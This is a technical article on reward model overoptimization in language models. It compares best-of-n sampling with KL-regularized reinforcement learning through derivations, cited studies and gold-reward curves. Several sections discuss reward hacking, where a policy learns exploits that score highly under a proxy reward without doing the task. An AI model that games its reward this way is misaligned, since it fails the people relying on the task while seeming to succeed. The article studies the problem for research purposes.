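# What best-of-n experiments can and cannot reveal about overoptimization in reinforcement learning

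## Two ways to optimize a model against an imperfect reward

Best-of-n sampling gets higher-scoring answers from a language model without changing the model. It draws n answers to a prompt, scores each one, and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead changes the model gradually until high-scoring answers become common. AI developers use RL to turn a raw text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. In both methods, the score only approximates what the developer wants, so with enough optimization the score keeps rising while the answers get worse.

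Best-of-n takes much less compute than RL, so researchers often use it to study overoptimization and then apply the results to RL. They disagree about how well those results transfer.

### What a reward model gets wrong

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and RL researchers call this distribution a policy. The base model, or starting policy, is the model before anyone optimizes it against the score.

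For many tasks the score comes from a reward model, a second neural network that takes in a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. People find it easier to compare two answers than to write a perfect one, so the training data usually consist of comparisons. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, gave labelers a Reddit post with pairs of summaries and asked which summary was better. They then took a language model, added an output for the score, and trained it until the scores predicted the labelers' choices. The usual formula, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, take from a 1952 statistical model of paired comparisons, turns a difference in scores into a probability:

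$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(A)-r(B))}}$$

Here r(A) is the score of answer A. If A scores one point higher than another answer, people should pick A about 73% of the time. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing.

Lambert (2026), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, calls this signal "at best a proxy objective". The comparisons cover a tiny share of the answers a model could give, and labelers often disagree. On ordinary summaries, the larger reward model of Stiennon and colleagues matched an individual labeler's choice 70.8% of the time, slightly more often than two labelers matched each other (68.6%). But the reward model's mistakes are systematic, and optimization pushes the model being trained toward answers that the reward model overrates.

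The proxy reward is the imperfect score that a method optimizes. It can come from a reward model, a language model acting as judge, or a suite of software tests. The gold reward is the score that an experimenter treats as the truth and never optimizes directly. It can come from human raters or from a larger reward model that stands in for them, as in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022).

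Answer length is a clear example of a proxy going wrong. When labelers improved a summary by making it shorter, other people preferred the improved version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model of Stiennon and colleagues scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) showed a strong correlation between reward and length across 4,000 outputs of a fine-tuned model. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal (2023) ran RL with a reward that measured only length, and it reproduced most of the improvement over the starting model that RL with a learned reward model gives. Length bias remains a problem, and *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) proposes another correction for it, which it tests with best-of-n among other methods.

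Length is a useful signal up to a point, so the failure takes a while to appear. If someone asks why bread rises, a full sentence is better than a single word, and a short paragraph that mentions yeast and carbon dioxide is probably better than the sentence. Eight paragraphs with a history of baking are worse than one, but a reward model biased toward length still scores them higher. Overoptimization is this later stage, where a method has pushed the proxy reward so far that the gold reward levels off or falls.

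Stiennon and colleagues trained several policies against an early reward model, each under a different amount of optimization pressure, and asked people to compare the results with reference summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries, but heavier optimization made them worse, and eventually the reward model's predictions ran counter to human preferences. The RLHF Book's lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation* describes a recurring pattern of this kind in training runs, where the training reward keeps rising while separate evaluations peak and then decline.

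### Selecting answers and changing the model

Best-of-n applies pressure in three steps:

1. Draw n independent answers to a prompt from the base model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Return the answer with the highest proxy reward and throw the rest away.

The next prompt starts from the same place, because nothing in the model has changed. Raising n raises the pressure.

RL begins in much the same way and then does something else with the scores:

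1. Sample answers to a batch of prompts from the current model.
2. Compute the proxy reward of each answer.
3. Change the model's weights so that answers which scored better than expected become more probable, and answers which scored worse become less probable.
4. Sample again from the changed model, and repeat, often for hundreds or thousands of steps.

The common algorithms differ mostly in step 3. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how far each update can move the model from the previous step's policy. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several answers to the same prompt and credits each one by how far its reward is above or below the group's average.

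Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows as the model drifts from the base model, or they cap the drift. This is KL-regularized RL, and its exact optimum is the tilted distribution. Stiennon and colleagues used such a penalty partly to stop the policy from producing summaries unlike any the reward model had seen.

The dispute depends on the difference in step 4. Best-of-n always samples from the same base model, but RL samples from a model that it keeps changing. Gao and colleagues write that best-of-n "searches very locally around the initial policy", while each RL step starts from wherever the previous one ended. If the base model gives a certain answer once in ten million tries, best-of-64 will almost never return it, however well it would score. Under RL, any update can raise or lower the probability of that answer, even one caused by earlier, quite different answers.

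### Measuring how far a policy has moved

To compare the two methods, researchers need a measure of how far each has moved from the base model. They nearly always use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write $\pi_0$ for the base model and $\pi$ for the optimized policy, both for one fixed prompt. Then

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}\right]$$

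To compute the KL divergence, one draws answers from the new policy, takes the natural logarithm of how many times likelier each answer is under the new policy than under the base model, and averages the results. The KL divergence is measured in nats and is zero when the policies are identical. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a blog post on the mathematics of best-of-n, gives a reference case. If a procedure samples from the base model until an answer lands in some chosen set, then returns that answer, its KL divergence from the base model is minus the logarithm of the set's probability under the base model. A procedure that accepts only the top 1% of answers, by any ranking, therefore has a KL divergence of log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

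For best-of-n a short derivation gives the new distribution and its KL divergence. Let F(y) be the reward's cumulative distribution under the base model, meaning the chance that a single draw scores no higher than y, and suppose that no two answers have the same reward. All n draws score no higher than y with probability $F(y)^n$. Subtract the probability that all n score strictly lower, and what remains is the chance that best-of-n returns y:

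$$\pi_n(y) = F(y)^n - \big(F(y)-\pi_0(y)\big)^n \approx n\,\pi_0(y)\,F(y)^{n-1}$$

The approximation on the right holds when each answer is very improbable, and becomes exact in the limit where the rewards form a continuum. Any of the n draws could be the winner ($n$), that draw has to be y ($\pi_0(y)$), and the other n−1 draws have to score lower ($F(y)^{n-1}$). Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as before, and it comes close to n times for the highest-ranked answers, where F is close to 1. At the median, F is one half, so with n = 16 an answer there becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

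The KL divergence follows from the ratio $\pi_n(y)/\pi_0(y) = nF(y)^{n-1}$, whose logarithm is $\log n + (n-1)\log F(y)$. For a random draw from the base model, F(y) is uniform between 0 and 1. For the winner of n draws, it is therefore the largest of n uniform numbers, with density $nu^{n-1}$. The mean of its logarithm is

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1}\log u \; du = -\frac{1}{n}$$

and substituting this gives

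$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_0) = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

At a given n, the KL divergence is the same whether the reward model is good or bad, so an experimenter knows it before scoring any answers. The table gives some values. Its last column is the highest possible chance that the winner outscores one fresh draw from the base model, with ties counted as half. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that this maximum is n/(n+1).

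| n | KL divergence (nats) | Highest win rate against one base draw |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 99.998% |

The returns shrink quickly. Going from 1,000 draws to 60,000 means sixty times the sampling for about four more nats.

### When the formula is only a ceiling

For years, papers gave log n − (n−1)/n as the exact KL divergence of best-of-n, but Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound. Their simplest counterexample is a model with two equally likely answers, one with reward 1 and the other with reward 0. Best-of-n returns the better answer with probability $1-2^{-n}$. Since that probability only rises from one half toward one, the true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or about 0.69 nats, whereas the formula gives 3.17 at n = 64.

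The formula fails here because the n draws repeat one another. Once the best answer has turned up, more draws add nothing. If no single answer has a probability above δ, Beirami and colleagues show that the formula overstates the true value by at most 2n(n−1)δ, so it is accurate when n²δ is far below 1. Long, open-ended answers usually meet that condition easily. A 200-token answer whose tokens each had probability one half would have a probability of about $6\times10^{-61}$, so repeats would be very unlikely at any realistic n. Short factual answers may not meet the condition. For the prompt "What is the capital of France?" the formula was already loose at around n = 20.

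Another of their examples bears more directly on rare, high-scoring behaviour. They built a model with five possible answers in which the best one has a probability of one in 10,000 and the other four share the rest equally. As n grows, the true KL divergence levels off early, near log 4 (about 1.4 nats), because best-of-n keeps returning the second-best answer. It climbs again only when n nears 10,000 and the best answer begins to appear. The formula rises smoothly throughout, showing neither the plateau nor the late climb.

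Pass/fail rewards, such as a test suite that a program either passes or doesn't, violate the assumption that rewards are distinct. With such a reward, best-of-n can at most return a passing answer every time, so by the reference case above, its KL divergence stays below minus the logarithm of the base model's pass rate. If the pass rate is 25%, the limit is 1.4 nats, even at n = 60,000.

The true KL divergence from the base model is never larger than the formula's value. Beirami and colleagues point out that published curves of reward against KL divergence that rely on the formula therefore never make best-of-n look better than it is.

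### Why researchers use best-of-n anyway

The obvious reason to use best-of-n is that it needs no training and has only n to tune, whereas RL has a learning rate, clipping range and penalty coefficient. The RL run for the larger model of Stiennon and colleagues took roughly 320 GPU-days. They also liked that best-of-n depends only on the order of the scores, so rescaling the reward in any way that preserves the ranking doesn't change which answer is chosen. In RL the scale matters, because doubling the spread of the reward doubles its weight relative to the same penalty.

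One batch of N answers, scored once, is also enough to estimate the best-of-n result for every n up to N. If the answers are sorted by proxy reward from worst to best, the answer at rank i is the winner in $\binom{i-1}{n-1}$ of the $\binom{N}{n}$ possible groups of size n. The estimate is the sum of the answers' gold rewards, each weighted by that share. Best-of-n also does well in practice. OpenAI reports that for WebGPT, a model that answered questions by browsing the web, best-of-64 beat the RL-trained version, though perhaps partly because best-of-64 got to visit many more pages.

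Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2026) stress in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that best-of-n works only as well as the proxy reward that selects the answers. The compute it needs also limits how much optimization pressure it can apply. According to OpenAI's post, RL on tasks such as summarization typically reached around 10 nats before the true objective started to fall, and best-of-n would need about 60,000 answers per prompt to go that far.

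Some researchers treat best-of-n as a faithful stand-in for RL. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian et al., 2024) supports this view with a proof that, for simplified models and rewards, best-of-n approaches the best policy under a KL limit as answers grow long. Others consider best-of-n too narrow a probe, because picking among samples from a fixed model leaves out anything that becomes likely only after training has changed the model. A middle position is that samples from the base model can be used to predict where reward hacking will start, but not how it will develop. Reward hacking is a policy's use of exploits, which are answers that earn a high proxy reward without doing the task.

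## The case for best-of-n as a stand-in: it comes close to the best policy under a KL limit

On plots of reward against KL divergence, best-of-n often matches, and sometimes beats, RL methods built to optimize that trade-off. Yang and colleagues explain this by arguing that KL-regularized RL has one ideal result for each prompt, and that any policy earning almost as much reward at the same KL divergence must resemble it. Since best-of-n earns almost as much, experimenters can use it to learn roughly what ideal KL-regularized RL would produce, without doing the training.

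How much this supports depends on how close "close" is.

### The optimum and its neighbours

Take one prompt, with base model $\pi_0$ and proxy reward r. KL-regularized RL looks for the policy that maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

The number β sets how much KL divergence a point of reward is worth. A large β makes drifting from the base model cheap. Now define the tilted distribution, which multiplies each answer's base probability by an exponential of its reward and rescales the result to sum to one:

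$$\pi_\beta(y) = \frac{\pi_0(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]$$

Writing out the KL divergence in J and collecting terms gives

$$J(\pi) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log Z - \frac{1}{\beta} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta)$$

The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when $\pi = \pi_\beta$, so the tilted distribution is the unique optimum. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) uses the same identity to measure how far other policies fall short of this optimum. A policy's shortfall in J is exactly its KL divergence from the tilted distribution, divided by β.

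A hard cap on KL divergence leads to the same family of tilted distributions. The policy that maximizes reward with a KL divergence of at most Δ nats from the base model is the tilted distribution whose β makes that divergence exactly Δ. Any other policy within the cap that earned as much reward would score at least as well on J, which is impossible because the tilted distribution is the unique maximizer of J.

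The second step of the argument, Lemma 2 of Yang and colleagues, follows from similar algebra. For any policy π,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = \big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) - \Delta\big] + \beta\big[\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]\big]$$

A policy's distance to the optimum is its KL divergence minus Δ, plus β times the difference between the optimal policy's reward and its own. If a policy stays within the KL cap and its reward is within ε of the optimum, it is therefore at most βε nats from the optimal policy. The lemma holds regardless of how the policy was produced, so it applies equally to best-of-n and PPO.

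### A worked example

Suppose the scores of the base model's answers are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and n = 16. The highest of the 16 scores has density $16u^{15}$ and mean 16/17, or about 0.9412. The KL divergence of this distribution from the base model's is log 16 − 15/16, or about 1.835 nats.

The tilted distribution for this reward has density proportional to $e^{\beta u}$. For the β needed here, its mean is 1 − 1/β and its KL divergence is log β − 1, with errors below one part in a million. Setting log β − 1 equal to 1.835, the KL divergence of best-of-16, gives β = 17.03 and a mean of about 0.9413. The mean for best-of-16 is only about 0.0001 below this, which is the highest any method could reach at that KL divergence.

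By the lemma, this shortfall corresponds to a distance of 17.03 × 0.00011, or about 0.0019 nats. For general n the distance is close to $1/(2n^2)$. The two distributions still differ in places. For instance, best-of-16 cuts the probability of an answer at the median roughly 2,000-fold, while the tilted distribution cuts it only about 290-fold. But both put so little probability there that the difference hardly matters.

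By Pinsker's inequality, if two distributions are D nats apart, the probability of any event differs between them by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$. At 0.0019 nats that is about 3 percentage points. The lemma guarantees such a small difference only when the mean reward is very close to the optimum. A policy with the same KL divergence and a mean reward of 0.931, only 0.01 below the optimum, could lie 0.17 nats from the optimal policy. Pinsker's inequality would then allow the probability of an event, such as the use of an exploit, to differ by up to 29 points.

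If the aim is to maximize win rate against the base model, the uniform example applies to any reward without ties. Without ties, the ranks of base-model answers are always uniform, and an answer's rank is its chance of outscoring one fresh draw. Best-of-16 wins 94.12% of the time, and the best possible policy at the same KL divergence, 1.835 nats, wins 94.13%. *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling* (2024) builds on this near-optimality. It places best-of-n in a common class with the distributions that training-based methods aim for, then trains a model to imitate best-of-n. The trained model reached high win rates with little change in other attributes of its answers.

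*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) studies a variant called Best-of-Poisson, in which the number of sampled answers follows a Poisson distribution. When rewards are uniformly distributed, it is numerically almost indistinguishable from the optimal tilted distribution, so it can replace that distribution when the latter is hard to compute.

### Which rewards give a good match

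But RL usually maximizes the average score rather than the win rate, so the size of each score matters. *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) works out when best-of-n and the tilted distribution agree exactly on an answer drawn in a single step.

The condition is short to derive. Best-of-n multiplies an answer's base probability by $nF^{n-1}$, where F is the reward's cumulative distribution, and the tilted distribution multiplies it by $e^{\beta r}/Z$. The two factors are equal for every answer only if F is itself an exponential function of r:

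$$F(r) = \exp\!\Big(\frac{\beta}{n-1}(r-b)\Big) \quad \text{for } r \le b$$

Here b is the highest possible reward. Under this distribution, most answers score close to b and a few score much lower. If the condition holds for one n, it holds for every n, with β proportional to n − 1.

Other shapes match less well. The table gives my-sized examples at n = 16, where each optimum has the same 1.835 nats as best-of-16.

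| Scores of base-model answers | Mean score, best-of-16 | Mean score, optimum | Distance from optimum (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential below a ceiling of 0, average −1 | −0.0625 | −0.0625 | 0 |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.9412 | 0.9413 | 0.002 |
| Normal, mean 0, standard deviation 1 | 1.77 | 1.92 | 0.29 |
| Exponential above a floor of 0, average 1 | 3.38 | 4.29 | 0.70 |

The match worsens as the upper tail of the scores gets longer. When the scores have a ceiling, best-of-16 loses little or none of the available gain. It achieves 92% of that gain with normal scores and about 72% with an exponential upper tail. When the upper tail is long, a few rare answers score far above the rest, and the tilted distribution shifts much more probability to them than best-of-16 does.

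An exact match is also impossible because answers come from a finite set. For d equally likely answers whose rewards follow the ideal curve, Balasundaram and Rameshwar calculate that the resulting gap is $n/(8(n-2)d^2)$ to leading order, or about 0.000014 nats with n = 16 and only 100 possible answers. The shape of the reward matters far more than the finite number of answers.

Yang and colleagues had already compared the two distributions numerically, using random base models and random rewards over K possible answers. For K above 1,000, the distance never exceeded 0.01 nats for any n up to 1,000. For K below 10, it stayed under 0.5 nats, which by Pinsker's inequality still allows a difference of 50 percentage points in the probability of some event.

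The exact condition may explain the first result. In that setup, the reward is the logarithm of a random probability. If those probabilities come from uniform random numbers, rescaled to sum to one, their logarithms have exactly the exponential shape in the condition, so the setup itself makes the gap tiny. If they come from exponential random numbers instead, a rough calculation for very large K puts the gap at n = 1,000 near 0.45 nats. The results of such checks therefore depend heavily on how the random rewards are generated, and real reward-model scores aren't generated in either way.

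### Long answers

The main theorem of Yang and colleagues covers answers of many tokens. It assumes the model draws each of the m tokens independently from one fixed distribution p, and that the reward is a sum of per-token scores. Two answers with the same token counts then have the same probability and reward, so token order doesn't matter.

The proof works by asking which mixes turn up. By a classical result, Sanov's theorem, a base-model answer has a given mix t with probability of roughly $e^{-m D_{\mathrm{KL}}(t \| p)}$. Draw $n = e^{m\delta}$ answers, and mixes within δ nats of p will appear among them, while mixes farther away almost never will. Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring mix that appeared. But "the highest reward within δ nats per token of the base model" is just the problem that the tilted distribution solves, so the winner's mix converges to the optimum's. The conclusion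 is

$$\lim_{m\to\infty} \frac{1}{m} D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi_\beta) = 0 \quad \text{with } n = e^{m\delta}$$

They illustrate this with a vocabulary of three tokens that have base probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, where the first token scores highest. With a budget of 0.11 nats per token and ten-token answers, n is about 3, and they describe the average mix from best-of-3 as "remarkably close" to the optimum.

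In this example, best-of-n falls well short of the optimum, which raises the first token's share from 20% to about 39%. Even picking whichever of three base-model answers has the most copies of that token would give an average of only 3.07 copies in ten, or 31%. The main reason is the choice of n. The formula $n = e^{m\delta}$ sets the KL divergence of best-of-n to log n, but the true value is about one nat lower once n is large. For n = 3 it is at most 0.43 nats, against a limit of 1.1. About seven draws would reach the limit and bring the share to roughly 35%. A gap of one nat makes almost no difference per token in a very long answer, but it is most of the limit in a ten-token answer.

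Balasundaram and Rameshwar remove the least realistic assumption, that tokens are independent. In their version, each token depends on a fixed window of earlier tokens, which makes the text a Markov chain. The reward is a sum of local scores over neighbouring steps. The optimum is also a Markov chain, and the same limit holds, again divided by m.

This does extend the result, but a limit of this kind relies on the chain revisiting its states many times, so that averages converge. A modern language model conditions on everything written so far, so the same full context never recurs within a 200-token answer. The theorem formally covers such a model if the window is long enough, but it implies very little about answers of the length people study.

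### What a vanishing gap per token leaves open

Yang and colleagues conclude in their abstract that the two distributions "must be close in KL divergence". But they prove, as Balasundaram and Rameshwar later do, that the gap divided by the number of tokens goes to zero, which still allows the total gap to grow.

With normally distributed token scores, best-of-n stays close to the optimal policy per token, but the total KL divergence between them grows with answer length. For a 200-token answer with a budget of 0.05 nats per token, or 10 nats in total, the optimal policy's average reward is 4.47 standard deviations above the base model's, and best-of-n with n = $e^{10}$ reaches about 4.04. The KL divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy is about 0.9 nats, or 0.005 nats per token. Each doubling of the answer length, at the same budget per token, adds about a third of a nat to the total.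 At 0.9 nats, Pinsker's inequality barely limits how much the probability of an outcome can differ between the two policies.

The per-token measure is even weaker for small n. Best-of-16 on a 200-token answer has a KL divergence of 1.835 nats from the base model, or about 0.009 per token. If scores are normally distributed, the best policy under that KL limit is exactly 1.835 nats from the base model, so the base model is also within about 0.009 nats per token of the best policy. Since the base model passes this test, passing it can't show that best-of-16 behaves like RL.

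Best-of-n differs most from the optimum on rare, very high-scoring answers. Yang and colleagues conjecture that the unusual outcomes of best-of-n follow the same law as those of the optimum. A simple bound is evidence against this, since the best of n draws is at most n times as likely to exceed a given score as a single draw. In the 10-nat example, the optimum scores more than one standard deviation above its own average about 16% of the time, but best-of-n exceeds that same score only about once in 2,000 tries. Exploits that earn exceptional scores would fall in this range.

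### How far the theorems reach

The required number of draws, n, grows exponentially with answer length. At 0.05 nats per token, a 200-token answer needs an n of about 22,000, and a 400-token answer needs about 485 million. The theorem is exact only where n is too large to sample in practice.

Real rewards are also generally not sums over tokens, although Balasundaram and Rameshwar give attribute control and repetition penalties as cases where local scores arise naturally. Whether a proof is correct or a program passes its tests depends on the whole answer, and a single wrong token can change the result. Learned reward models also score whole answers. The one-step results avoid this problem by treating a whole answer as a single draw, but they need the reward to have the right shape.

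The theorems also cover one prompt at a time, while RL normally uses one penalty for all prompts. *Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n by a tilted distribution "with some strong assumptions", and in that approximation the tilt depends on the spread of each prompt's rewards. If rewards are normally distributed, best-of-16 has a KL divergence of at most 1.835 nats on every prompt. A fixed penalty that gives 1.835 nats on one prompt gives four times as much, about 7.3 nats, on a prompt whose rewards have twice the spread. Best-of-n would need about 4,200 draws to match that on the second prompt. An experiment that uses the same n for every prompt will therefore understate how far RL moves the policy on prompts where the reward model's scores vary most.

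Perhaps the largest gap is that these theorems compare best-of-n with the optimum, which no training run is guaranteed to reach. Liu and colleagues describe the KL-regularized objective as the target and PPO as a practical way to approximate its solution. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes training as finding the policy closest to the tilted distribution among those a given network can represent. Even the closest policy may be some distance from that distribution.

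The argument for best-of-n as a stand-in is strong for RL runs that use KL divergence efficiently, but it offers little for runs that don't. Gao and colleagues found that PPO tends to use more KL than best-of-n for a similar gain. Suppose that in the uniform example an RL run reached the same mean reward as best-of-16 but used 5 nats. By Lemma 2, it would lie about 3.2 nats from the optimum at 1.835 nats, and the theorem would give no reason to expect it to resemble best-of-16.

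### What follows for the gold reward

Everything so far concerns the proxy reward. Conclusions about overoptimization need the gold reward.

If the total KL divergence between best-of-n and the optimum is D nats, and the gold reward lies between 0 and 1, then their average gold rewards differ by at most $\sqrt{D/2}$, whatever the gold reward is. In the uniform example, the difference is at most 0.03. If one method has begun to overoptimize by more than that, so has the other. This is the best argument for using best-of-n to study the optimum, but it requires the total divergence to be small. A small divergence per token or a similar proxy reward isn't enough.

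None of this shows that the gold reward is high. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the regret of best-of-n, which is how much less gold reward it gets than a good comparison policy. The paper assumes a reward model whose average squared error is ε² on the base model's answers. One term in the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/n, because drawing more answers turns up better ones, and another grows like $\sqrt{n\varepsilon^2}$, because it also turns up more of the reward model's mistakes.

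With the best choice of n, the regret of best-of-n scales as $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, and Huang and colleagues prove that it can't do better in general. The best possible method achieves $\varepsilon$. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.01 gives a regret of 0.046 for best-of-n and 0.01 for the best possible method. Best-of-n matches the best possible method, apart from a logarithmic factor, if no answer is more than a modest number of times as likely under the comparison policy as under the base model.

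They add that the tilted distribution can also miss the optimal guarantee. This mildly supports using best-of-n as a stand-in, since neither method is safe from the reward model's errors, but it doesn't show that they fail on the same prompts or at the same KL divergence. The method they propose raises an answer's probability in proportion to its reward above a threshold, whereas the tilted distribution raises it exponentially. The proposed method's guarantee doesn't get worse as n grows.

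Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach a more favorable conclusion by using different measures. They judge a method by its gold win rate against the base model, and the reward model by how often it misranks pairs of base-model answers. By these measures, best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. They argue that these measures fit practice better because people train reward models on comparisons and often evaluate with comparisons too.

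One step of their proof guarantees that the gold win rate of best-of-n falls below its proxy win rate, n/(n+1), by at most n times the pairwise error. With a pairwise error of 1%, the guaranteed gold win rate rises to 81% at n = 9, drops to 78% at n = 16, and falls below 50% at around n = 48. This overoptimization curve describes a worst case, and real curves may be much gentler. With an error of 30%, the guarantee is below 50% for every n.

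Sriraman and Block stress that best-of-n still hacks the reward when n is too large. They propose picking at random from the top 1/M of the answers, with M fixed, instead of taking the single best one. Drawing more answers then makes the selection more precise without making it more extreme.

Experiments show the same rise and fall. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, ran best-of-n with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and a learned reward model on GSM8K, school mathematics problems where the gold reward is whether the answer is correct. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at n = 512. On BigBench-Hard, a benchmark of difficult reasoning tasks, it fell from a peak of 17.3% to 1.7%. The KL divergence at n = 512 is at most 5.2 nats.

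## What gold-reward curves show when both methods are run

Testing whether RL overoptimizes the way best-of-n does requires running both methods against the same proxy reward and scoring the results with the same gold reward. Gao and colleagues did this in 2022 with models from the GPT-3 family, and several later experiments use their setup or test their formulas.

### A large reward model in place of human raters

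Drawing such a curve with human raters would take a very large number of comparisons, because the differences are small and each curve needs many points. Gao and colleagues instead used a 6-billion-parameter reward model from InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following model, as the ground truth. The proxy reward models had the same architecture but only 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

A policy with 1.2 billion parameters, already fine-tuned on human demonstrations, wrote pairs of answers to ordinary instructions, and the gold model labeled the higher-scoring answer in each pair as better. The experimenters trained the proxies on 90,000 of the resulting 100,000 comparisons and tested them on the rest. They dropped the two smallest proxies, which did barely better than chance. They shifted all scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold reward to a variance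 of one. A gold score of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

They ran best-of-n with n up to 1,000 at first and up to 60,000 later. For RL, they used PPO with mostly default settings and no KL penalty in nearly all runs.

The curves are averages over many prompts, and results for single prompts are much messier. On the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", with a 12-million-parameter proxy, the proxy score kept rising as n grew, while the gold score rose, fell and rose again. The proxy's top choice among 10 answers was "A sponge", with a gold score of 0.48. At n = 100, the winner was a sentence about a tornado full of sharp debris, which had a much higher proxy score but a gold score of −0.34. At n = 30,000, the winner described a pothole and had a gold score of 0.55.

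### Two formulas and their peaks

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Averaged over prompts, the gold reward followed a different simple formula for each method:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

The coefficients a and b depend on the method and on the proxy's size and training data. Broadly, a measures how fast optimization raises gold reward, and b measures how fast overoptimization reverses that gain.

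For best-of-n the slope of the curve is a − 2bd, which reaches zero at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad \text{with a peak gold reward of } \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

One of the paper's captions gives a/2b as the maximum score, but by the formula that is the position of the peak and not its height. For RL the slope is a − b − b log d, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b-1}, \qquad \text{with a peak gold reward of } b\,e^{a/b-1}$$

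The two curves also fall differently after the peak, whatever the coefficients are. If x is d divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gain that remains is 2x − x² for best-of-n and x(1 − log x) for RL. At x = 2, which is four times the peak's KL divergence, best-of-n has lost all of its gain, while RL still has 61%. RL loses all of its gain only at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence.

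The table uses invented coefficients, chosen so the curves have roughly the relationship Gao and colleagues describe. They are a = 1 and b = 0.25 for best-of-n, and a = 0.5 and b = 0.18 for RL.

| KL divergence (nats) | n needed for best-of-n | Gold reward, best-of-n | Gold reward, RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 147 | 1.00 (peak) | 0.75 |
| 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 | 0.91 |
| 16 | 24 million | 0.00 | 1.00 |

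With these numbers, RL peaks at 35 nats with a gold reward of 1.07. Best-of-n peaks at 4 nats, and stopping RL there would give only 70% of RL's maximum gain.

The RL peak is also very sensitive to b. Gao and colleagues found that b was smaller for larger proxies, while a stayed almost constant for RL. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the proxy's size. If b falls by a sixth in the invented example, the best-of-n peak moves from 4 to 5.8 nats, but the RL peak moves from 35 to 106 nats. A small error in the fitted b therefore matters far more when predicting how long to run RL than when predicting the best-of-n peak.

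### How firm the formulas are

The evidence is better for the best-of-n formula. Gao and colleagues chose it using data up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats, and only then collected data up to n = 60,000, or 10 nats. The formula predicted the new points well, although the sixtyfold increase in n extended d by only about 30%, from 2.4 to 3.2.

For RL they fitted the formula to the early part of each curve and extended it, but they had already settled on its form after experimenting with the data. The formula also has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they doubt that it holds near the origin. A version with a finite slope there made much worse predictions at high KL divergence. They tried a power law as well,

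$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d^{\gamma})$$

and the best fits for RL had a small γ, at which the power law closely resembles the logarithmic formula. The best-of-n formula is the same power law with γ = 1. So the two methods may not follow separate laws so much as sit at different points in one family, with a much gentler decline for RL.

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, applied the RL formula to a third kind of method. Direct alignment algorithms, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), train the policy on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, without a separate reward model and without sampling from the policy during training. The researchers trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven strengths of KL penalty. In place of a gold reward, they used GPT-4's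 comparisons of the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

Quality rose and then fell as the KL budget grew. Gao and colleagues' RL formula fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in KL divergence, but their best-of-n formula, a quadratic in d, fitted about as well as the RL formula. A good fit to one formula is therefore weak evidence about what kind of optimization produced a curve. Steep declines are also harder to see in win rates because, unlike Gao and colleagues' gold scores, win rates can't go below zero.

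### The choice of axis

Gao and colleagues found that RL needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to damage it. Best-of-n is a poor guide to RL when the two are compared by KL divergence, because its gold reward peaks much earlier.

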